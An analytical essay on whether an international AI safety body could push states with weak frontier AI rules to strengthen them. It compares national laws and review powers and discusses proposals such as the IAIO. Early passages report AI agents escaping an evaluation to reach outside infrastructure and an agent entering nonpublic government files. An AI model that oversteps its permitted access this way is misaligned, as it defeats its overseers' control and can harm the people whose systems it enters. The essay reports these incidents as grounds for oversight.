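# Whether an international AI safety body could make lagging states raise their standards

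## National AI safety rules and the states that lag behind

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, with abilities that could endanger public safety. Most of their developers work in the United States and China, but people use the models almost everywhere. No world authority sets safety rules for them, so rules on testing, security and accident reporting come from individual jurisdictions, which may be states, parts of states such as California, or unions of states such as the European Union. Some jurisdictions have binding laws, while others rely on promises from companies or have no rules on frontier AI.

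Several proposals would create an international body to compare national rules with a common benchmark, an agreed list of requirements or outcomes. A jurisdiction whose rules or enforcement fall below the benchmark counts as a laggard. It is much less clear what the body could do about a laggard. It might publish its finding, refuse to recognise the rules (rejection) or order the government to adopt stricter ones (compulsion). Rejecting a rule does not change it, so it matters a great deal whether rejection can in practice lead governments to strengthen their rules.

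### How weak rules in one state reach the others

A company can build an AI system in one country, host it in another and serve users worldwide, under different rules in each place, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* If the developer loses control of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, nobody can recall them, and even governments that never approved the model must deal with its effects.

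AI systems can also cause harm before they are released as products. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into nonpublic files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Both incidents happened during testing, so even the world's strictest law on AI products would not have helped Australia much. The relevant rules were those on how a company tests models in its own laboratory, which the developer's home jurisdiction is best placed to write and enforce.

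Other damage travels through shared software. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. (Stricter rules might not have prevented this one, since somebody has to find flaws in order to fix them.)

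Strict action by one country can also affect people in others. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

### Regulatory competition

Governments also worry about losing developers to each other. Regulatory competition, in which jurisdictions adjust their rules to win or keep firms, can push safety rules down. Suppose a government can gain G in investment and tax by loosening its rules, which adds an expected harm H spread over the whole world. If its own residents bear only a share s of that harm, the government benefits whenever G is larger than sH, but the world as a whole loses whenever H is larger than G. If s is 1% and H is 100, any gain between 1 and 100 benefits the government while leaving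 the world worse off. The world's loss is probably larger in practice, because when a developer merely moves, its new host gains what its old host loses. The old host can foresee this and may loosen its own rules first.

Strict rules in one market can also raise standards elsewhere. The EU's AI Act covers providers that put a model on the EU market wherever they have their headquarters, so a firm cannot avoid it just by moving. The political scientist David Vogel called this upward pull the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Firms that want to sell in a large, strict market build to its standard, and sometimes find it cheaper to use that standard everywhere. But this works only for a market that firms cannot afford to leave, and only for rules that apply to selling. If a duty on training or internal testing applies only where the work takes place, a developer can escape it by moving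 the work.

The evidence on how often developers would move is mostly prediction by interested parties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, argued that some services might withdraw from US states where compliance becomes too difficult. Rules can also weaken without anybody leaving, as they did in Colorado. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and the governor signed a lighter replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

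### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the most developed binding AI law. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for a breach. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

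The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The legal changes since October concern other parts of the Act. The most visible, in force from 2 December, is a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

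In the United States, the binding rules for developers come from state governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal policy is voluntary so far. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary process, which Biometric Update contrasts with the binding duties in California and the EU. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology chiefs signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The accord is also voluntary, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In October three federal agencies added ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent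 takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

The administration has also tried to restrain the states. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Congress has passed no statute that overrides those laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have made federal requirements the maximum by barring states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would make them a minimum instead, so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*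 (2026). She has not released the full text. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), though Democrats will control both chambers from January.

China regulates AI by type of service. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a survey by a Beijing-based writing group, lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, labelling of AI-generated content, human-like interaction and AI agents. These rules deal more with how companies offer AI to the public than with models' dangerous capabilities.

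The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. The law firm TLT (2026) thinks policymakers there still favour practical tools and risk frameworks over AI-specific regulation. This may be starting to change. On 12 October the government announced that it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including loss of control over autonomous systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It tabled an amendment a week later.

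Sources disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, writing in *Cyber security* after MPs debated the bill in late November, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from losing oversight or control of an agent. Either way, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. For now, Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the state's AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

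### Four kinds of laggard

Which of these jurisdictions lags depends on the benchmark, so whoever drafts it has a lot of influence over who has to change. If the benchmark is binding duties on developers, the EU passes, while the UK and the US federal government fall short. If it is the ability to test a frontier model properly, the UK looks strong, since its institute tests the most powerful models before release and is about to receive another £120 million. The EU looks weaker at testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 employees a few days before its powers began. China would do better under a benchmark that gave weight to labelling synthetic content.

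Governments also fall behind for different reasons, and pressure that moves one may do nothing to another.

Some lagging states lack the capacity to regulate. The World Internet Conference's survey examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found the high-income ones better prepared overall. Fewer than 30% of the 24 had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey warns against reading its results as a ranking, and a published arrangement may work badly or not at all. A lower-income state might, for example, copy the EU's text into its own law but employ nobody who can check a developer's test results. Such a government would probably need help more than pressure.

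Other governments could regulate AI but prefer not to. India's 2025 guidelines are deliberately non-binding, and Singapore relies largely on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, alongside sector-specific rules, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* Neither is necessarily careless about safety. Singapore's foreign minister, for example, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September.

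In Utah, a 2026 bill, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it. A lagging jurisdiction's legislature may therefore be divided, with some of the resistance coming from a higher level of government.

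A government may also use light rules to attract firms. The plausible case is a small state with cheap electricity that offers a developer room for data centres and promises no inspections, even though its officials may be capable of carrying them out. Unlike a government that is merely reluctant to regulate, such a haven gains when other states become stricter, because its offer is then worth more. Raising the common benchmark could therefore give it more reason to stay below it.

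Leading AI powers can reject outside review whatever their domestic rules. The United States and China did not sign the call for control of frontier models that 22 leaders backed in September. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Declining to sign a declaration is weaker evidence than turning away an inspector. China also hosted the July signing of an agreement among 29 countries to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, so its objection may have more to do with who does the reviewing. But a review system without these two countries would miss most frontier developers, which are based there.

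### What binds a state

A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, a rule codified in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Custom is a partial exception, because a general practice that states accept as law can bind a state that never signed anything, unless that state objected persistently while the custom was forming. National practice on frontier AI was so uneven in December 2026 that such a custom had probably not yet formed.

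A state has general authority over its territory, but an international organisation has only the powers its members give it and those it needs to carry out its tasks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside the work that the WHO's members had assigned to it. Similarly, an AI body authorised to examine national rules and publish findings would not thereby gain the authority to rewrite those rules.

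A government that joins a treaty can, however, agree in advance to be bound by later decisions, including those it votes against, as EU members routinely do. The difficulty is getting the right governments to join. A state that lacks capacity can gain from membership, while a haven or a leading power has good reasons to stay out or to accept only weak terms. The convention Singapore proposed would still have to specify whether an international body has its own enforcement powers or leaves implementation to national governments, according to Biometric Update.

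The UN Security Council could bind states that refuse to join an international AI safety body, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council must first find a threat to international peace before it can impose binding measures. The United States and China are permanent members, and either can veto such a measure.

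## What a power of review can and cannot do

A power of review is the authority to examine a jurisdiction's rules and make a finding about them. Bodies with this power differ a lot in what they may do after the finding. To see the differences, suppose an international body uses a benchmark with three requirements, and three member states have the rules below.

| | Safety testing before release | Reporting of serious incidents | Audit of developers |
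|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | By an independent laboratory | Within 72 hours | Every year |
| State A | By an independent laboratory, repeated after major updates | Within 24 hours | Every six months |
| State B | By the developer itself | Within 15 days | None |
| State C | No rule | No rule | No rule |

State A exceeds the benchmark throughout. States B and C both lag, but only B has a law for the body to examine.

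### Five powers

The weakest power is to demand information. Once the body has this power, officials in all three states have to start answering questions about what their law requires, how many inspectors enforce it and how many incidents developers reported last year. B's officials may discover that nobody has been counting incidents. C's can answer fully and truthfully by saying that C has no rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, can already send governments "mandatory information requests" about their oversight of aviation safety.

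A body that can only review states' standards has to trust the answers states give. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) rank self-reporting as the least intrusive form of monitoring, followed by reviews of a jurisdiction's rules and then inspections of large data centres. They expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

The body could also publish a comparison, perhaps the table above with a page of comments on each state. This would not oblige any government to act, though B's technology minister may have to explain the 15 days to journalists. The comparison can cover C as well, because reviewers can read official gazettes without permission. The World Internet Conference's survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, uses tiers from S down to D for some of its indicators, and it places a country with none of the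 basic arrangements in D without its government having to submit anything.

A stronger power is to reject rules, or to refuse to certify the jurisdiction that made them. B would then have no certificate, but its government would still have no duty to act and its law would stay in force. US law treats rulings of the World Trade Organization (WTO) this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, when the WTO adopts a report finding that an American law breaks a trade agreement, federal law stays the same until Congress or the executive branch changes it.

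Under a backstop rule, the body's own requirement applies wherever a state's rule is missing or rejected. Developers in B and C must then find an independent laboratory, report incidents within 72 hours and prepare for an audit, without their governments having to pass new rules first. Somebody also has to check that the developers comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that five of nine dedicated AI regulators had no enforcement powers. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, only the EU had given that body the power to act on its findings. In most of these jurisdictions, a backstop would need new national powers or inspectors sent by the international body.

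Finally, the body could order states to change their rules and fine them if they don't. It might tell B and C to adopt all three requirements within twelve months or pay €1 million a day. B's ministry would immediately have to start drafting a bill, and C's would have to plan a regulator as well. Nothing would change for developers at first, because the old rules apply until the new ones pass. Either government could also lose the vote in its own parliament, and would then be fined even though it had tried to comply.

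This ranking reflects how much each power requires of a government. If the powers were ranked by how hard they are for a stubborn government to frustrate, the backstop might come above the order, since a government can ignore an order and pay, while a backstop takes effect without action by its legislature. Both would need the state's consent in advance, and the United States, the most important state, has been hostile to the idea. Axios (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI.

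### Why rejection alone does not raise standards

Suppose the body can only reject rules. It approves A's rules and rejects B's as too weak, but B's developers go on testing their own models and taking up to 15 days to report an incident. If the treaty also makes a rejected law void, the rejection lowers protection in B, because B then has no law at all and even the slow reports stop.

C has submitted nothing for the body to reject. B's government may even conclude that legislating was a mistake, since C did not legislate and escaped criticism.

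The general argument that a reviewer can only reject goes like this:

1. Review acts on rules that already exist.
2. Rejection withdraws or withholds approval of those rules.
3. Withdrawing approval does not create a new rule.
4. So rejection does not raise standards.

The argument is sound if it concludes only that no stricter rule exists at the moment of rejection. It is weaker as a prediction, because B's parliament may respond to the finding by passing a stricter rule.

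Some governments would probably raise a standard that the body had rejected. If B copied its 15 days from an older law without much thought, a reasoned rejection may be enough to make it change the number. Fear of competition could also be holding B back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states would want assurance that others are keeping to the same standards and not undercutting them. A credible finding that A enforces its strict rules might let B tighten its own without expecting developers to leave for A.

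At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for AI that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) replied that voluntary compliance would make the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". This criticism of voluntary standards is slightly overstated, because a suggestion can be useful to a government that already wanted to act. But a suggestion won't do much about a government that prefers weak rules, and will do even less about a haven that makes money from them. People usually want a stronger body to deal with these cases.

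### Three additions that change the result

A treaty could add a duty to have rules that meet the benchmark. The body could then examine the absence of a law, and C would be in breach even though it had submitted nothing. The duty would need to refer to the benchmark, because C could meet a duty to have "a law on frontier AI" by passing a single sentence asking developers to be careful.

Under a backstop rule, when the body rejects B's testing rule, its own testing rule takes effect in B. Without a backstop, voiding a weak law would leave B with no rule in its place. The treaty could apply the backstop to each requirement separately, so that B keeps the parts of its law that pass.

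The third addition is a benefit that depends on approval. Rejecting a law still creates no rule, and all three premises of the argument remain true. But B loses a benefit, such as the right to sell AI services in A, until its parliament passes a better law. The condition also applies to C, which has no certificate either.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions. Participating states would use their own laws to ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold exports such as specialised chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might have to take part in the regime to get access to AI technology or computing resources.

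Of the three, only the benefit could work on a state that never joined. Within the limits of its trade agreements, A can decide what to import from C whether or not C has signed anything.

### What it means to force a state

"Forcing" a state to raise its standards may mean putting it under a legal obligation, making it worse off if it refuses, or leaving it no real alternative. An international body can do one of these without the others.

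A legal obligation is a requirement that the law treats as mandatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) contrasts obligations with rules such as the one that a will must be signed. Someone who leaves a will unsigned has done nothing wrong, but the document doesn't count as a will. Certification works in much the same way, because an uncertified state has failed to meet a condition but has not broken a duty. This is why the IAIO could do without special treaty powers. Trager and colleagues say that states' incentive to conform would come from their own interests and from the link to trade rules.

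The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished having an obligation from being obliged. Someone threatened at gunpoint may be obliged to hand over a wallet but has no obligation to do so. Similarly, if losing A's market would ruin B's technology industry, B may be obliged to change its law without having an obligation to change it.

Whether a penalty is a price or enforces a duty matters when a state is willing to pay. Suppose a haven earns €500 million a year from the developers it hosts. A penalty of €1 million a day costs it €365 million a year, so it comes out €135 million ahead by keeping its loose rules. If the penalty is just a price, paying it gives the haven the right to keep those rules, but if it enforces a duty, the haven is still in breach after paying and the other members can keep demanding that it change its law. An English court took the second view of domestic law in 1984,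 when it held that nobody can obtain the right to disobey by paying "a penalty or a licence fee".

Trade lawyers have disagreed about whether a state that loses a WTO case must bring its law into line, or may compensate the other side and keep the law as it is. *WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* addresses this question. Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, rejected the view that states may "buy out" of the obligation and called Schwartz and Sykes's approach markedly deficient. An AI treaty should probably say explicitly which it intends, since a rich haven would interpret any silence in its own favour.

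A penalty for refusal can still change what a government does, even if the government has no obligation to comply. In the earlier model of regulatory competition, a government benefits from loose rules only when G exceeds its own share of the harm, sH. A penalty P raises that threshold to sH + P. Delay makes P smaller. If the body takes three years to rule and penalizes only what happens afterwards, the government can keep weak rules for those three years without penalty.

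In the strictest sense, a state is forced only when the outcome doesn't depend on what it decides. The philosopher J.R. Lucas defined force by what happens to people however much they resist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, article on coercion). A backstop rule comes closest to this, because it applies in B even if every member of B's parliament votes against it. B could still tell its courts and regulators to ignore the rule, so the backstop constrains B's developers more securely than it constrains B. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) contrasts such accounts with the now more common view that coercion works by putting pressure on someone's will through threats, as an import condition does.

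### A state that changes its law to regain a market

Suppose A and other large markets stop buying AI services from uncertified states, and B loses €400 million a year in exports. Seven months later, B's parliament adopts independent testing, 72-hour reporting and yearly audits, and the markets resume buying from B. Did anyone force B to adopt these measures?

The pressure on B looks a lot like coercion as Robert Nozick analysed it in 1969. In his account, one party coerces another when it credibly announces that it will make a choice less attractive and the other avoids that choice at least partly for that reason. A and its partners said they would keep their markets closed while B had weak rules, and B changed the rules to get its sales back. This was not compulsion, because B had no legal obligation to change and no higher authority imposed a rule on it.

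Whether A threatened B or made it an offer depends on the baseline for comparison. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat would make someone worse off than the baseline, while an offer would make them better off. The baseline may be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. B had been selling in A for years, so the closure was a threat compared with what normally happens. If C had never sold AI services abroad, the same import rule would look more like an offer to C, which could gain a market by passing a law.

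The moral baseline depends on whether B was entitled to sell in A. Some philosophers think that only illegitimate proposals coerce, so an employer who tells a worker to do the job or lose it is not coercing the worker. On that view, A does not coerce B if it has the right to decide which AI services to admit, but it might if it had promised B access in a treaty. Others say that a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, even though the order is lawful. On their view, A might be coercing B even if it is entitled to close its market.

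Offers can be coercive too, according to some of the philosophers Kiener discusses. David Zimmerman thought that an offer coerces when the person making it is actively keeping the other from a better position. If A's group cut off C's supply of chips and then offered access to AI as a reward for certification, the offer would fit his description fairly well. Joel Feinberg looked at whether the person "has no choice" but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. By his test, the size of a state's economy matters. A loss of €400 million is 0.04% of a €1 trillion economy, which B's government could easily bear, but it is 10% of a €4 billion economy.

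Most theorists also think that A coerces B only if B acts because of A's pressure. If B's parliament passed the same law because an AI agent had shut down one of B's hospitals in the sixth month, A did not coerce B, even though the order of events looks the same from outside. Similarly, in real cases from aviation or finance, a state that reformed after losing access may have done so because of the loss, but we can't tell without knowing what else happened in between.

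For AI safety, whether B's new law lasts probably matters more than whether A's conduct counts as coercion. B changed its law to have access to A's market, so it would lose that reason for keeping the law if A dropped the import condition. B could then repeal the law without breaking any promise. If a treaty also required B to meet the benchmark, repeal would breach the treaty even after A had dropped its condition.

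### Old laws and periodic review

If a body reviewed only new laws, when governments submitted them, it would leave existing weak laws unreviewed. B's 15-day rule would stay outside the system until B chose to amend it, and C could avoid review forever by never legislating.

A power of review could also discourage improvement. Suppose B's government wants to shorten the deadline from 15 days to 7. The amended rule is better, but it still misses the 72-hour benchmark, so the body rejects it. If rejection prevents the amendment from taking effect, B keeps its 15 days. If rejection costs B money, B has a reason to leave the old rule alone. Governments might also hurry weak laws through before the system began.

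Periodic review avoids this because the body reviews every member on a fixed schedule, say every three years. It examines all the rules then in force, along with any that are missing, so it covers B's law despite its age, and C cannot escape review by keeping quiet. The body can also credit B for moving from 15 days to 7 while still recording that B falls short.

Even A would need to be reviewed again, because a good law can become weaker even if no one amends it. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 operations, and note that regulators would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms become more efficient. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, so a law with a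 fixed threshold would gradually exempt models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

The benchmark needs revision for the same reason. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes regular reviews and updates of AI safety standards. But an update puts little pressure on a state that can keep a certificate it earned under an earlier version. Certificates would need to expire, and legislatures would need some time after each revision to change their laws.

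Three years between reviews is also a long time in frontier AI. With 60 members, a three-year cycle means 20 full reviews a year. A yearly cycle would mean 60, which the body might manage only by reading the laws and skipping the inspectors' records. A compromise with fewer reviews would keep the three-year cycle and add an early review when a state repeals a major rule or one of its developers has a serious accident.

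## What the proposed AI bodies would be allowed to do

Only two of the main proposals would clearly have an international body judge a state's AI law: the International AI Organization (IAIO) and an agency that the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed in 2025. Most of the rest would check developers' models, agree on technical standards or bring governments together to talk. Some of the official texts describe powers so vaguely that later negotiations could define them in almost any way.

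### What the IAIO would certify

When Trager and colleagues designed the IAIO in 2023, they assumed that the countries leading in AI would soon regulate it at home. The IAIO would check whether a state had written the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. State B from the earlier example would fail because its law lets developers test their own models. A country that copied State A's law would also fail if its regulator had no engineers.

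The certificate covers a whole jurisdiction, so it treats careful and careless developers in the same country alike. A developer in B might lose foreign customers because B's law is weak, however careful the developer was. A careless developer in A would keep its customers until A's regulator caught it.

Trager and colleagues prefer to certify jurisdictions partly to protect secrets. International inspectors who learned how a leading model works could pass its algorithms to a rival, on purpose or by accident. If national regulators do the inspecting, they can act as a "firewall" between developers and the international body. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to respond faster to violations.

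The same secrecy makes it harder to write the standards. To set a good threshold for computing power, for example, the IAIO might need to know how efficient the best algorithms are. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it, much as governments share intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without revealing their sources. They concede that this may be less persuasive. B's government would probably ask why it should rewrite its law based on evidence only A has seen.

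The IAIO proposal includes one possible set of standards, built on three licences, though the IAIO could work with others. A developer would need a licence for each frontier model and would have to tell its regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware. The firm itself would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. Data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 specialised chips, would need the third. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects, and they would have to report customers who were training frontier models. An unlicensed developer would therefore have trouble finding a data centre to use.

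The proposal covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, so a state could earn its certificate while its army trained a dangerous model with no outside oversight.

A government that wants to comply but lacks the staff could ask the IAIO to monitor its developers. The IAIO would do the technical work, and the government would still punish violations. Poorer states would save the cost of building an agency, and their certificates might also be more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, similarly said that people trust a lift inspection less when the building's owner has carried it out. The arrangement would not help where a government prefers weak rules, because that government would not ask for monitoring.

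Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for leading nuclear states. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them a say over the standards the IAIO uses to judge their own laws.

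### What happens to an uncertified state

In the basic version of the plan, each state chooses whether to adopt the import bans and chip controls that give the certificate its force. A ban might cover any AI product whose supply chain includes an uncertified jurisdiction.

The import rule would also cover products developed with the help of AI, and would depend on where that AI was trained. A developer could not move its training to a country with lax standards and then sell the result at home. This would close a gap in laws that apply only where the work takes place. But customs officers can't easily tell where software was trained. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

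The basic version also encourages free-riding. Suppose A bans B's AI services, but State D, which has a certificate, keeps buying them because they are cheap. D gets the cheap services and any extra safety that A's ban produces. A's government then has to explain to its own companies why they are paying more than their competitors in D.

In the strong version, the IAIO would certify only states whose laws restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions. D would have to stop buying from B or lose its own certificate, and with it access to the markets of A and the other members. Governments usually struggle to find the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each may hope that another will do it. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply unless governments made the political effort to change the rules. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked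 well in some aspects of shipping regulation, which the International Maritime Organization oversees.

They expect the strong version to need more political will at the start. If a few key markets left, the remaining members would have to choose between trading with them and keeping the rule, and the agreement might shrink back to the basic version or collapse.

If the United States refused certification, for example, Canada and Japan would have to ban American AI products to earn certificates themselves. They would probably decline to join, or press for a benchmark low enough for the United States to pass. The basic version avoids this problem by letting members exempt American products. But then the regime would have little effect on many of the developers that matter most, and a small haven could fairly complain that the rules applied only to countries too weak to object.

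Trager and colleagues think a small group of states may need to start the system and add members later. Like-minded states would share technical information more readily, but outsiders might see the standards as someone else's and feel less bound by them.

Because national laws impose the consequences, neither version needs a treaty giving the IAIO special authority. Trager and colleagues compare this to the US Transportation Security Administration's assessments of foreign airports. They also note that governments set up the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without a treaty. Founders could therefore move quickly, though A's ban would have to comply with its existing trade agreements, an issue the paper discusses in an appendix.

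### Chip controls, audits and inspectors

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules on frontier AI. Like the IAIO, the agency would certify these rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Export controls are therefore the main consequence of failing certification in Belfield's plan, whereas they are optional in the basic IAIO plan.

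A chip ban would quickly affect a haven, which needs chips to fill the data centres it has promised to developers, but the chips it already owns would keep working. The ban would also have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed recent proposals and recommended a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a set amount of computing power, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The network would have little reason to grade B's statute, because developers in B would face the audits whatever the statute required. B's government would still have to let the auditors in and make its developers obey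 a pause.

In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority similar to the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects directly. Trager and colleagues describe plans of this type as having a single institution carry out inspections and refer violations to the UN Security Council. They doubt that the nuclear model would work well for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's inspections verify only what states without nuclear weapons have declared. An AI inspectorate would most need to visit the United States and China, which can both veto the Council's measures, so referring them would have little effect.

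OpenAI returned to the idea of an international organisation in June 2026. According to Gizmodo, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it should make coordinated action possible, including slowing frontier development when needed. Slowing development everywhere would demand more of governments than any national law now in force, and would be hard to do if even one capable state did not join.

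If State C joined the conditional treaty, auditors could examine its developers even though its parliament had passed no legislation. If it stayed out, only the trade restrictions in the IAIO's and Belfield's plans could apply to it.

### What governments have signed

Finland and Norway launched the most ambitious official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. It had 22 signatories that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

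The Call briefly and cautiously recommends that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests inspections, but "verification" could mean checking governments, developers or data centres. The Call does not propose a review of national law, although its wording would allow one.

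The Call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. The list stayed open, and a missing name didn't always mean opposition, since Britain and France signed a similar declaration in Paris seven weeks later.

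That declaration deals mainly with what developers and governments should do themselves. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it on 9 November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also backed the September Call. The other four were Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that signed, but the first list of signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI, the United States or China.

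The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use.

The declaration would not help much against a laggard, however. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If B's regulator allows developers to test their own models, a developer that does so complies with B's standard. If C's government has not established or recognised any standards, the promise adds little there. The signatories' only commitment on international arrangements was to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help.

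President Emmanuel Macron told a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by video message that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) by 23 November. He also argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of market access. The nine leaders who signed first had not included that condition in the text.

At the close of the Bridgetown summit, which the UN and Barbados jointly hosted, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, along with support so that every country could put these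 into practice.

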